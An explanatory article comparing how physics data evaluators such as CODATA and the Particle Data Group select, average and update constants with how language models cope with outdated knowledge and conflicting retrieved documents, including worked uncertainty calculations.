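# What Curated Reference Databases Teach About Keeping AI Factual Claims Current and Sourced

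## What data evaluators do and what a language model knows

A curated reference database is a collection of facts that specialists select, check and periodically reissue so that other people can look up a value without reading the literature behind it. Physicists, chemists and engineers have used such collections for most of a century. An entry usually comes with an uncertainty, a release date and a reference to the measurements behind it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer many of the same questions, and many others, in plain sentences that may include none of these. A statement from either source can be right when it is recorded and wrong later, and a reader often cannot tell from the statement alone whether it is still right.

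### Compilations and evaluations

A compilation gathers published data, and an evaluation also judges it. Munro (2003), in *Data Evaluation*, a practice guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the work as assessing collections of data for reliability, completeness and consistency. Evaluators of physical constants then combine the measurements they accept into a recommended value, the single figure they advise everyone to use until their next release. Munro argues that few engineers know enough about every measuring technique to judge a reported number themselves, so they need recommended values from someone who does.

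Nuclear physics maintains both compiled and evaluated data. The National Nuclear Data Center's *Experimental Unevaluated Nuclear Data List (XUNDL)* (2022) compiles data from about 250 articles a year, and for two journals the compilers start work while the article is still in submission. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Evaluated Nuclear Structure Data File (ENSDF)* holds recommended data for every known nuclide (an atomic species with a given number of protons and neutrons). To produce these data, evaluators critically review all the available experiments and supplement them with theory and trends across neighbouring nuclides. They evaluate about 220 nuclides a year. The National Nuclear Data Center's slides, *Integration of XUNDL into ENSDF*, put the evaluation cycle at roughly twelve years and describe XUNDL as unevaluated but "generally very up to date". A physicist may therefore find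 a newer half-life in XUNDL but a more trustworthy one in ENSDF.

### CODATA and the Particle Data Group

CODATA is the Committee on Data of the International Science Council. In 1969 it set up a Task Group on Fundamental Constants to recommend values for quantities such as the mass of the electron, along with conversion factors between units. The group's first three sets came from 1973, 1986 and 1998, and since 1998 it has produced a new one every four years. *CODATA recommended values of the fundamental physical constants* (Mohr, Newell and colleagues, 2025) documents the current set, which is based on data available by the end of 2022. NIST had published the numbers a year earlier in a wall chart, *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024). The group has sixteen members, most of them from measurement institutes. They cannot settle each constant separately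 because equations link the constants. The 2022 calculation therefore solved for 79 quantities at once from 133 pieces of input data.

The Particle Data Group (PDG) is an international collaboration headquartered at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. It began with wallet cards of particle properties and now produces the *Review of Particle Physics*, which it updates every year and publishes in a journal every second year. About 230 physicists from 170 institutes contribute, according to *The 2025 Review of Particle Physics* from the Marietta Blau Institute, which is one of those institutes. The newest edition adds 3,200 measurements from 903 papers, according to the Particle Data Group's *Highlights of the 2026 Edition of the Review of Particle Physics* (2026). The 2022 edition included 44,695 measurements from earlier editions. The Review both compiles and evaluates data.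 Its Particle Listings record the individual measurements, and its Summary Tables give the values and particles that the group endorses. In 2026 the editors added several recently observed mesons to the Summary Tables because they now consider them established.

The PDG takes most of its table of constants from CODATA, and CODATA takes the tau lepton's mass and two other quantities from the PDG.

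### How to read 137.035 999 177(21)

The fine-structure constant, α, is a pure number that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force between charged particles. It is close to 1/137, so people often quote its inverse, which the Particle Data Group's *Physical Constants* (2026) gives as 137.035 999 177(21).

The spaces only group the digits. The figure in parentheses is the standard uncertainty, meaning one standard deviation. Its two digits apply to the last two digits of the value, so (21) stands for 0.000 000 021. If the errors follow a bell curve and the evaluators have judged their size correctly, the true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying within one standard deviation, between 137.035 999 156 and 137.035 999 198.

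Other entries in the same table follow the same rule. The strong coupling constant, 0.1180(9), has one digit in parentheses, so its uncertainty is 0.0009. Newton's gravitational constant, 6.674 30(15) × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, has an uncertainty of 0.000 15 before the power of ten. That is about 22,000 parts per billion, against 0.16 for the fine-structure constant, and the notation lets a reader see at a glance how much less precisely physicists know the gravitational constant. An entry with no parentheses, such as the speed of light at 299 792 458 metres per second, is exact by definition. A row of dots after the digits marks an exact number whose decimals continue beyond those shown.

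### What a model holds in its weights, and what it looks up

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts text well. After training, the weights stay fixed. A survey of the field, *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), writes the trained model as P_θ(y | x), the probability of an answer y given a question x, where θ stands for the fixed weights. The model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can state without looking anything up. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that the weights hold this knowledge only implicitly. An editor can't open an entry for the governor of Pennsylvania and correct it, for example. This makes updates expensive and the provenance of a claim (the record of where it came from) hard to trace.

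Parametric knowledge is therefore a snapshot that goes out of date. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) give the example of Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model for which they use a training cutoff of September 2022. When they asked it who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Tom Wolf, although Josh Shapiro had replaced him by then. Such an answer may show no sign of being outdated. Across six models, existing methods that look for uncertainty, inconsistency or signs of untruth did no better than chance at identifying questions whose answers had changed since the cutoff.

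The word "snapshot" is slightly misleading, because the training text spans many years and the weights can retain both an old fact and its replacement. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 8,746 dated hand-overs of posts such as head of state, chief executive and head coach, using four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). In 4 to 10 percent of the cases where a model could demonstrably produce the newer name, depending on the model, it still rated the older name as more likely when the question mentioned no date. Starting the question with a date, as in "As of 2024, who is...", brought out the newer name in 61 to 81 percent of these conflicts. So an outdated answer does not always mean that the model lacks the newer fact. The rates may not hold for the leading systems, because the models tested were small by current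 standards and had no training as chat assistants.

Retrieval is the usual remedy. A search component scores a store of documents against the question and picks the closest matches. The system gives the model those documents along with the question, and the model writes its answer from both. In the survey's notation, the probability becomes P(y | x, d), where d is the retrieved document. A model that works this way is called retrieval-grounded. Its operators can add this morning's news to the store without changing the weights, and they can show the user which page an answer came from.

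The search component usually scores pages by relevance, and a page stays just as relevant to a question when its contents go out of date. For example, NIST still hosts Munro's guide, whose list of symbols gives the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy, as 1.380 658(12) × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The current value is exactly 1.380 649 × 10⁻²³. A system that took the constant from the guide would quote a superseded value, even though the source is a national standards laboratory's publication on how to judge data.

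Such pages can do a lot of damage even when the model could answer correctly without them. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy whose official answers had changed. Without documents, GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, correctly answered at least 92 percent of the questions they tried on it. When they gave it one outdated document per question, it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The documents were faithful to the official sources of their day. In parallel tests, four open models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100 percent of trials, and they followed outdated ones in much the same way.

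### Three ways a stated fact goes out of date

A statement can become outdated because someone makes a better measurement, because the world changes, or because people change a convention. The remedy depends on which of these happened.

The fine-structure constant, α, is an example of a value revised because of better measurement. In 2020 experimenters who measure the recoil of rubidium atoms reported a result about three parts in a billion below their own 2011 figure, after finding previously unrecognised errors in the older experiment. Another group later measured the electron's magnetism more than twice as precisely as before. Using both results, Mohr and colleagues lowered the recommended value of α by 4.5 times the uncertainty that CODATA had given it in 2018. Of the 43 other constants in their comparison of the 2018 and 2022 releases, 15, including the mass of the electron, shifted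 because their formulas contain α. These revisions don't require anything in nature to have changed between the two releases. The 2018 value of α was as far from the truth when it was released as it is now, but it took the later experiments to show this.

Facts about office-holders go out of date because the world changes. António Guterres is Secretary-General of the United Nations, but his term is due to end at the end of December 2026. In *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*, the United Nations promised a successor within the year, but ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that the Security Council still could not agree on one on 4 December. The date on which the fact would expire was therefore public well before anyone knew who would replace him. The old fact was correct, so better measurement would not have kept it from going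 out of date. A dated version, "in early December 2026 the Secretary-General was António Guterres", stays true permanently.

The magnetic constant, μ₀, which relates electric currents to the magnetic fields they produce, lost its exact value because of a decision. Until 2019 it was exactly 4π × 10⁻⁷ newtons per ampere squared, the value given in textbooks of the time. On 20 May 2019, a revision of the International System of Units (SI) gave exact values to the Planck constant h, the elementary charge e and two other constants. The speed of light c already had one. Since μ₀ equals (2h/e²c) × α, and h, e and c are now exact, μ₀ has the same relative uncertainty as α. The PDG's table now gives it as 0.999 999 999 87(16) times the old value, with a note that it is "no longer exact".

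The difference is negligible in practice, and the new figure agrees with the old one within its uncertainty, but the value can no longer be called exact. The revision also changed how μ₀ goes out of date, because each better measurement of α now shifts its value. It was 1 + 55(15) × 10⁻¹¹ times its old value in the 2018 release and 1 − 13(16) × 10⁻¹¹ times that value in the 2022 release. The opposite happened to the Boltzmann constant, which used to change with new experiments and now can change only if the units are redefined again.

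CODATA and the PDG built their databases for facts that people learn to measure better. The CODATA Task Group on Fundamental Physical Constants' *Report for the 26th meeting of the Consultative Committee for Units (CCU)* describes the group's mission as recommending values "based on all relevant data available at a given point in time". Combining old and new measurements assumes that they concern the same unchanging quantity. The recommended value for the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, draws on results reported in 2006 and 2021, which can be combined because the muon's magnetism didn't change between those years. A record from 2006 that names Kofi Annan as UN Secretary-General and one from 2021 that names António Guterres are both correct, but they can't be combined into a single answer because the officeholder changed.

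Changes of convention fall somewhere in between. CODATA managed the 2019 change well, and carried out a special adjustment in 2017 to supply the new exact values. But it had years of notice and a known starting date, and changes on that scale are rare in its field. Courts, software companies and online platforms change their rules frequently, often with much less warning.

Researchers mostly ask language models questions that the databases don't cover. Hossain and colleagues asked only about who holds particular posts, and Elbadry and colleagues asked about posts and ownership. Of the 317 reversals that Ahmed and colleagues collected, 230 concern law, software or platform policy, where someone changed a rule. The other 87 are medical and come closest to the physical constants. Doctors once routinely recommended vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures, and guidance of that kind is usually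 withdrawn because the evidence has improved, while the underlying biology has stayed the same. An evaluator's practice of weighing all the studies and attaching an uncertainty applies fairly directly to such medical questions. It helps little with who is governor of Pennsylvania, where it is more useful to record the date the term ends.

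## How evaluators reconcile conflicting measurements

When several laboratories measure the same constant, their results rarely agree exactly and sometimes differ by far more than their stated uncertainties allow. Evaluators first decide which measurements to use, then combine them into a weighted mean. If the results are more scattered than the stated uncertainties can explain, evaluators enlarge the uncertainty of the recommended value. The arithmetic for a single constant can be done by hand, but choosing the measurements takes more judgement and often affects the result more.

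### Choosing which measurements to use

The introduction to the 2024 edition of the Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* lists reasons why the editors may leave a measurement out of an average. A later result may supersede or include it, or it may not be independent of another measurement. The experimenters may have given no error, relied on assumptions that the editors question, or had a weak signal compared with other experiments. The editors also leave out most results that have appeared only in a preprint or conference report. Where experiments yield only upper limits on a quantity, the editors normally use just the strongest one. *Reviews, Tables & Plots* (Takahashi et al., 2026), the contents page of the newest edition, marks the introduction as revised, so some details may have changed.

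The rule on independence matters because an average treats each measurement as separate evidence. If two papers analyse the same data, counting both makes the result look more precise than it is. The same problem would arise with web pages, which often repeat a single original report.

The remaining reason for excluding a measurement is that it clearly conflicts with others that seem more reliable. The editors usually state how they decided which results were more reliable, but they admit that the criterion is sometimes "quite subjective". They also keep many of the unused measurements in the Particle Listings, separate from the ones they used and often with a comment explaining why, so a reader who disagrees with a choice can redo the average. The Listings are not a complete archive, though, and a reader has to go back to earlier editions for data that the editors consider obsolete.

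Evaluators of nuclear data face similar choices. Apgar, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) note in *Nuclear Data Evaluation Utilizing Bayesian Monte Carlo Methods* that evaluators have often rejected all of an experiment's data when it disagreed with other experiments. They point out that this practice, though accepted, introduces bias because it depends on the evaluator's discretion. In their study of the nuclei produced when protons strike copper, they assigned a 15 percent uncertainty to any measurement reported with no uncertainty or with one below 5 percent. This kept their model from fitting too closely to data that might be wrong. The PDG's rules, by contrast, treat a missing uncertainty as a reason to leave the measurement out.

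CODATA's 2022 adjustment excluded electron-scattering measurements of the proton's charge radius. This radius measures how far the proton's electric charge extends, and is about 0.84 femtometres (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres). Physicists can measure it by scattering electrons off protons, or work it out from the frequencies of light absorbed by ordinary hydrogen or by muonic hydrogen, in which a muon replaces the electron. The 2018 adjustment used all of these methods. For 2022, Mohr and colleagues dropped the scattering results because physicists disagree on how to extract a radius from the data, and different analyses give significantly different answers. Even whether the two most recent proton data sets conflict can depend on how physicists analyse the earlier one. An uncertainty calculated within one analysis doesn't cover differences between analyses. Excluding the scattering results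 also reduced precision only slightly, because they were more than ten times as uncertain as those from muonic hydrogen.

The remaining data still conflict. Ordinary hydrogen and deuterium give a proton radius of 0.8529(43) femtometres, while muonic atoms give 0.840 60(66), a gap of 2.8 times the combined uncertainty. CODATA recommends 0.840 75(64), which is almost the muonic value because the muonic data are much more precise.

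CODATA also left out the theoretical prediction for the muon's magnetism, which differed from the experimental value by 4.2 times their combined uncertainty. The prediction assumes that physicists already know all the particles and forces involved. If they don't, the measured and predicted values are different quantities, and averaging them could hide a discovery.

The group's policy on imprecise data has changed. For the 1986 constants, the evaluators tried several algorithms and then deleted 11 observations of very low weight, along with two older ones that had low weight and were somewhat discrepant. That left 22 items, according to an article in Europhysics News (1987). In 2022 they kept even measurements that contribute less than 1 percent to the value of the quantity they measure. Mohr and colleagues explain that they wanted the recommended values to reflect all the data because so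 many of the data disagreed.

### Weighted means and scale factors

Suppose that N experiments measure one quantity, and that experiment i reports the value xᵢ with standard uncertainty σᵢ. Each value receives the weight wᵢ = 1/σᵢ², so a measurement with half the uncertainty counts four times as much. The weighted mean and its uncertainty are

x̄ = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ  and  σ(x̄) = 1 / √(Σ wᵢ).

The second formula uses the stated uncertainties but not the measured values, so it gives the same result whether or not the experiments agree. Trassinelli and Maxton (2024), in *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data*, identify this as the main drawback of the standard method.

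Evaluators therefore check the scatter separately with a quantity called chi-squared:

χ² = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / σᵢ².

Each term is one measurement's distance from the mean, expressed in units of that measurement's uncertainty and then squared. If the experimenters judged their uncertainties well, the terms add up to about N − 1. The expected total is N − 1 rather than N because the mean is calculated from the same measurements, so it lies a little closer to them than the true value does.

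What the PDG does next depends on the ratio χ²/(N − 1). If the ratio is 1 or less and the editors know of no problem with the data, they accept the average as it stands. If it is somewhat above 1, they keep the average and multiply its uncertainty by the scale factor

S = [χ²/(N − 1)]^(1/2).

If the ratio is very large, they may decline to use the average or give it with an educated guess at the uncertainty. The introduction doesn't define "very large" numerically. For the masses of many short-lived relatives of the proton, the editors give only a range that they think probably includes the true value.

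A large χ² probably means that at least one group underestimated its error. The editors don't know which group, so they assume that every group underestimated its error by the same factor, S. Multiplying all the uncertainties by S brings χ² down to N − 1. The relative weights stay the same, so the mean doesn't change, and a reader can divide by S to recover the original uncertainty.

An imprecise experiment can add a lot to χ² while hardly affecting the mean. When the uncertainties vary widely, the editors therefore calculate S only from experiments whose uncertainty is below 3√N × σ(x̄), a cutoff they call arbitrary. If at least three experiments remain and their scatter is clearly too large, the Listings also include an ideogram, a curve that adds up one bell-shaped bump for each measurement. Readers can see from it whether a single value stands apart or the data split into groups.

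### A worked example with the fine-structure constant

Three experiments largely determine CODATA's 2022 value of the fine-structure constant α. A Berkeley group measured how strongly a caesium atom recoils when it absorbs or emits light, and a Paris group did the same with rubidium. In *Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment* (2022), Fan, Gabrielse and colleagues measured the magnetism of a single electron suspended in a magnetic field, then calculated α from the theory that relates the two. Their value could therefore be wrong if either the measurement or the theory is. All three results for 1/α begin with 137.035 999 and differ in the next three digits.

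| Experiment | Next three digits of 1/α | Share of total weight | Distance from the mean, in the experiment's own uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium recoil (2018) | 046(27) | 9.7% | 4.9 below |
| Rubidium recoil (2020) | 206(11) | 58.7% | 2.6 above |
| Electron magnetism (2022) | 166(15) | 31.6% | 0.8 below |

The weights are 1/27², 1/11² and 1/15², or 0.00137, 0.00826 and 0.00444, which add up to 0.01408. The weighted mean of the three-digit endings is therefore

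(0.00137 × 46 + 0.00826 × 206 + 0.00444 × 166) / 0.01408 ≈ 178,

and its uncertainty is 1/√0.01408, or about 8.4. Taken at face value, the result would be 137.035 999 178(8).

The scatter is far too large for that. The three terms of χ² are 23.8, 6.6 and 0.6, which add up to about 31 instead of the expected 2. If the errors followed bell curves of the stated widths, a total this large would occur about twice in ten million. *Electron g-2 Foreshadowing Discoveries at FCC-ee* (2023) reports that the caesium and rubidium values alone differ by 5.5 times their combined uncertainty.

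The PDG's formula gives S = √(31/2), or about 3.9, and raises the uncertainty from 8.4 to about 33. CODATA's evaluators instead multiply the uncertainties by an expansion factor large enough that no measurement differs from the fitted value by more than twice its enlarged uncertainty. The caesium result lies 4.9 of its original uncertainties from the mean, so the factor must be at least 2.44. Mohr and colleagues used 2.5, which gives 178(21). The published value, 177(21), differs slightly because it comes from a larger calculation that involves other constants.

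The two rules give different answers because the PDG's factor, S, depends on the total misfit of all the measurements, while CODATA's depends on the worst one. Suppose one measurement lies r uncertainties from the mean and all the others lie very close to it. CODATA's factor is then r/2 and the PDG's is r/√(N − 1). These are equal for five measurements. The PDG's factor is larger when there are fewer, as here, and smaller when there are more. Someone who reads "(21)" or "(33)" after a value therefore needs to know which rule the evaluators followed. The PDG might not have published an average for α, since χ²/(N − 1) is about 15.

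CODATA treats conflicting calculations in the same way. Two groups had computed a coefficient in the theory of the electron's magnetism as 6.737(159) and 5.863(90), a difference of 4.8 combined uncertainties. Mohr and colleagues multiplied both uncertainties by 2.1 and used the weighted mean, 6.08(16). But since the coefficient has only one correct value, a gap this wide very likely means that at least one group had made a mistake or underestimated its uncertainty. If one of the two results was right, the mean is less accurate than that result.

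### The full adjustment and the gravitational constant

In the joint adjustment of 2022, the evaluators wrote an equation for each of the 133 inputs that expressed it in terms of the 79 unknown constants. A computer then searched for the values of the constants that minimized the weighted sum of squared differences between the measured and calculated inputs. For a single constant measured several times, this procedure reduces to the weighted mean.

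The expected χ² is 133 − 79 = 54, but the first calculation gave 109.6. A value that high would arise by chance only 0.001 percent of the time. Six frequencies of hydrogen and deuterium and the two atom-recoil measurements accounted for about 70 percent of the calculated χ².

A single PDG-style factor for the whole calculation would be √(109.6/54), or 1.42. CODATA instead enlarged the uncertainties only in the two groups of data that contained the conflicts, by the factor of 2.5 for the six inputs that determine α and by 1.7 for 60 inputs from ordinary and muonic atoms. Using one factor throughout a group preserves the relative weights within it. After these changes χ² was 44.2, and chance alone would produce at least that much scatter 83 percent of the time.

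Even so, one poorly fitting measurement can affect a whole group. The worst-fitting hydrogen frequency, which a Colorado group published in 2022, lies 3.4 uncertainties from the fitted value, and CODATA multiplied the uncertainties of all 60 inputs by half that figure, 1.7. This measurement contributes only 1.8 percent to the adjusted value of its own frequency and hardly affects the recommended constants, but it increases the uncertainties of several of them, including the proton radius. Mohr and colleagues call this "problematic" and ask for new measurements of all six frequencies.

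No equation links Newton's gravitational constant G to the other constants, so CODATA calculates it separately. The 16 measurements range from 6.6719 to 6.6756 (all values of G here are in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²). Their weighted mean is 6.674 30, with an uncertainty of only about 0.000 04 before expansion. A 2014 result from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, is 7.75 times its own uncertainty above the mean, and one from JILA, in Colorado, is 6.8 times its own uncertainty below. CODATA's rule requires multiplying the uncertainties by 3.9, which gives 6.674 30(15). The PDG's formula would give a slightly smaller factor, about 3.6, as expected with so many measurements.

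CODATA kept its 2018 value of G because no competitive new measurement had appeared by the end of 2022. One novel method, which uses the gravitational pull between vibrating beams, still had an uncertainty of 1.7 percent. The BIPM measured G twice, in 2001 and 2014, and its two results agree with each other but lie above the other 14. A later investigation of the discrepancy concluded that stray magnetic fields near the apparatus were unlikely to be responsible. The 2014 apparatus has since gone to NIST, where another team can repeat the measurement. Such work can find the cause of a disagreement, which applying an expansion factor cannot do.

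### When the majority is wrong

Evaluators who enlarge the uncertainties acknowledge that something is wrong with the data, but they leave the faulty experiment in the average. For the fine-structure constant, CODATA's enlarged uncertainty is large enough if the caesium experiment is wrong, but far too small if it is the only one that is right. If the caesium experiment is wrong, the other two results combine to 192(9), in the same three digits as before, which is within the uncertainty of CODATA's 177(21). If only the caesium experiment is right, the best value is 046(27), which is more than six of CODATA's enlarged uncertainties away.

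Mohr and colleagues point out that the rubidium and electron results agree better with each other than either does with the caesium result. A value that stands apart can still be correct. Taylor (1982), in *Numerical Comparisons of Several Algorithms for Treating Inconsistent Data*, examined several ways of averaging data that disagree. According to the Particle Data Group's summary of his findings, sometimes the stray measurements are wrong and sometimes the main body of data is, and the second case is "not infrequent". Designing a procedure that handles both cases well is difficult. Taylor concluded that the choice of procedure matters less than the choice of which data to include.

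The history of the fine-structure constant, α, shows that agreement among most experiments may prove little. The Paris group's 2011 rubidium result was consistent with the caesium value, but the 2020 result that replaced it is well away from that value. Counting agreeing experiments would therefore have given the caesium value more support in 2018 than in 2022, although the caesium experiment had not changed. The question was still open when *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments* (2025) described the caesium and rubidium recoil values as discrepant.

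The conflict matters because physicists use α to predict the electron's magnetism and so test the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics. With the rubidium value, the measured magnetism is 2.2 combined uncertainties above the prediction. With the caesium value, it is 3.7 below, according to *Electron g-2 Foreshadowing Discoveries at FCC-ee*. Averaging the two recoil values would give a prediction between these two and could make theory and experiment appear to agree. *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments* estimates that the test could be ten times more precise once physicists resolve the discrepancy.

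The PDG considers its own averages less exposed to this problem than the fundamental constants are. Many of the errors in its averages are statistical, which means they come from the limited number of events an experiment recorded and are fairly easy to estimate. Most of the error in the constants is systematic, which means some feature of the apparatus or the analysis shifts all the readings in the same direction. Experimenters can estimate such a shift only if they have thought of its cause.

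### Treating stated uncertainties as minimums

Trassinelli and Maxton propose an alternative that needs no common factor. They argue that a common factor suits measurements from different laboratories poorly, because each laboratory may have made a different mistake. They assume only that each stated uncertainty σᵢ is a lower bound, so the true uncertainty could be any larger number. The method is Bayesian, which means that it assigns probabilities to the unknown quantities, including the true uncertainties. Averaging over all the possible true uncertainties, with less weight on larger ones, makes the contribution of measurement xᵢ to the likelihood of a candidate value μ proportional to

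erf(|xᵢ − μ| / (√2 σᵢ)) / |xᵢ − μ|.

The function erf gives the probability that an error with a bell-curve distribution of width σᵢ is smaller than the distance |xᵢ − μ|. Far from the measurement, erf is close to 1, so the whole expression falls in proportion to 1/distance. The standard method uses a bell curve, which falls much faster. Values of μ far from a precise measurement become almost impossible, so one stray result can pull the mean a long way. With this expression, a stray result's pull weakens with distance. A computer multiplies the contributions of all the measurements and finds the μ with the highest product. The uncertainty comes from how sharply the product falls on either side of that peak.

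Trassinelli and Maxton tested the method on simulated measurements of a quantity whose true value was 1, with one very precise but mistaken result at 1.5. The standard method with a PDG-style factor gave 1.166(54), about three uncertainties too high, while their method gave 1.018(47). But their method is less precise when no measurement is mistaken. On simulated data without the mistaken result, its uncertainty was again 0.047, while the standard method came close to the true value with an uncertainty of 0.022.

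Among the measurements of the gravitational constant available for CODATA's 1998 value, a very precise one was far above the rest. Averaging them all with a PDG-style factor gives 6.6827(63). CODATA left the outlier out of the mean but multiplied the uncertainty by 37 to acknowledge it, and recommended 6.673(10). Physicists later found a large systematic error in the outlying experiment. Trassinelli and Maxton's method gives 6.6736(8) from all the 1998 data, without anyone deciding beforehand which result to distrust. Today's value is 6.674 30(15), so CODATA's judgement was also sound, but its uncertainty was about 12 times larger than that from Trassinelli and Maxton's method.

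In that case the stray measurement was wrong. The new method would do less well if most of the measurements were wrong, because it also favours values that cluster together. For the three α results, the formula gives roughly 191(28), almost the same central value as leaving out the caesium result. The uncertainty is larger than CODATA's, but the caesium value still lies about five uncertainties away.

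Trassinelli and Maxton's tests show why evaluators still need to select data, and they do not offer their method as a replacement for doing so. When they used only the measurements the PDG had selected, their averages agreed well with the PDG's, with uncertainties up to 2.2 times as large. When they used everything in the Listings, most results were still within two standard deviations of the PDG's. The mass of the charged kaon, a short-lived particle, fell outside that range because some of the additional measurements were strongly correlated and the method treated them as independent.

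Trassinelli and Maxton's calculation shows that no average is suitable for some quantities. The likelihood curve for the PDG's selected data on the proton radius has two separate peaks, and they recommend using the whole curve in further work. A single value with an uncertainty in parentheses would not show that the measurements support two different answers.

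## How models handle conflicting documents

A search for one fact can return ten pages with four different answers. Physicists who find four different values for a constant can combine them using weighted means and scale factors. Developers of retrieval-grounded models have no agreed procedure for reconciling conflicting answers, although users usually expect a single one.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of conflict. In a conflict between documents (inter-context conflict), two retrieved pages contradict each other. In a conflict with memory (context-memory conflict), a page contradicts what the model learned in training. Most early research concerned conflicts with memory. *WikiContradict* (Hou et al., 2024) instead tested language models on 253 cases built from contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had identified, and found that the models often struggled to recognise and handle them.

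Someone who finds two conflicting pages can compare their dates, publishers and evidence. What a model learned in training lacks these details, so a conflict between its memory and a document is harder to settle. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) describes how a search engine displayed advice to add glue to pizza sauce in May 2024, because its language model had faithfully repeated a joke from a forum. A rule of trusting memory over documents would have prevented this, but it would also make a model reject news about changes since its training.

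Pham Van and Tran show that any fixed rule has this weakness. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, and the retrieved document is right for a share π of the questions. A model that always repeats the document scores π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1 on average, which is 0.8 if 90 percent of the documents are right and −0.4 if only 30 percent are. A model that ignores the documents scores the same whatever π is. Choosing between the two rules therefore requires an estimate of π, which the documents themselves don't provide.

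The size of the disagreement between a model and a document doesn't show whether the model's own answer is right. One existing method compares a model's predictions with and without the document and gives the document more weight when they differ more. Pham Van and Tran measured this difference in Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024. When the document was wrong, the difference averaged 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it was also wrong. Similarly, an evaluator's χ² measures how much results disagree but doesn't show which are wrong.

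### Kinds of disagreement between documents

The best response to conflicting documents depends on why they conflict. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorted the search results for 458 questions into five categories. Two annotators read the pages for each question, and a third reviewed their decision.

| Category | Example | Suitable response | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
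| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Give one direct answer | 161 |
| Complementary information | Who has the biggest airport? | Combine the answers | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the debate neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Give the newest answer, and perhaps mention older ones | 62 |
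| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the false answer | 5 |

The annotators distinguished complementary answers from conflicting ones by asking whether one person could reasonably accept them all. For example, one page may name the largest airport by area and another the largest by passenger numbers, and both can be right. Data evaluators make the same check when they ask whether two experiments measured the same quantity. The counts don't show how common each category is on the web, because Cattan and colleagues took most of their questions from collections known to produce conflicts.

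Most of these categories have a counterpart in physics. An outdated page resembles a superseded value, and a false one resembles a faulty experiment. Studies that disagree about fasting are like the caesium and rubidium measurements of the fine-structure constant, because nobody yet knows which to believe.

Models often confuse the categories. Cattan and colleagues tested five models, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the right category for 65 percent of the questions. Choosing the wrong category can make an answer misleading even when every sentence has a source. When asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, one model presented a May 2022 figure of 258 and another page's "over 260" as if the sources disagreed. A better answer gave the March 2024 figure of 279 and described the smaller numbers as older.

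### Where search-based systems go wrong

When a model with a search tool gives an outdated answer, the search may have missed the right page, or the model may have had it and still answered wrongly. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes TREK, a study designed to find out which happens more often. The study uses 144 questions from three existing benchmarks, on subjects such as sport, finance and politics, with answers that typically change over days or weeks.

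The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its built-in search, answered 70.1 percent correctly. Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 48.6 percent correctly, and poor results from two outside search tools lowered that to 36.1 and 41.0 percent.

Hu and colleagues then traced the wrong answers to their causes:

1. People checked the benchmark's reference answer and the grading. In 86 percent of the cases where the reference was at fault, the cause was a change since someone wrote it. Usually the fact had changed, and sometimes the cited page no longer supported the answer.
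2. An automated test checked whether the system had retrieved the pages needed to answer, or others with the same information. If it hadn't, a language model judged whether the search queries had been adequate. Poor queries counted as a pre-retrieval failure, and good queries that missed the evidence counted as a retrieval failure.
3. The researchers ran the model again with only the right evidence. If it still answered wrongly, they recorded an interpretation failure, such as misreading a table.
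4. If it answered correctly, they ran it once more with the right evidence and all the other pages from its search. A wrong answer this time meant that the other pages had misled it, which they called distraction.

A wrong answer could result from both the search and the reasoning that followed. For GPT-5.4, 88.9 percent of the reviewed failures involved reasoning after retrieval, and 27.8 percent involved the queries or the search. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100 and 23.1 percent. Distraction was the main cause, although misinterpretation became more common on harder questions. The automated labels agreed closely with human checks. The percentages are rough because the samples were small. Together with the reported significance tests, they imply only 18 reviewed failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. The gap between reasoning and search failures is still too large to be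 explained by chance.

### What misleads a model that has the right page

Live search results change too often for a repeatable experiment, so Hu and colleagues also gave models fixed sets of documents. Each set contained the right evidence along with misleading pages. One question was about the record for most Album of the Year wins. An outdated page, from before February 2024, listed two people as tied with four wins each. An off-target page named Taylor Swift, who holds the narrower record among artists. Many off-target pages were newer than the correct one, so a model couldn't succeed just by choosing the latest page. That strategy usually worked in two earlier benchmarks, because almost all their misleading pages were older than the correct ones.

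The researchers made two more kinds of misleading page themselves. They put new dates on outdated pages without changing the claims, as some websites do to attract readers. They also had a language model copy correct pages but replace a name or other detail with a false one. Both kinds had invented web addresses, such as totally-real-news.info, which a careful reader might distrust.

| Documents supplied | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
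|---|---|---|
| Right evidence only | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| With outdated and off-target pages | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| With redated and falsified pages as well | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

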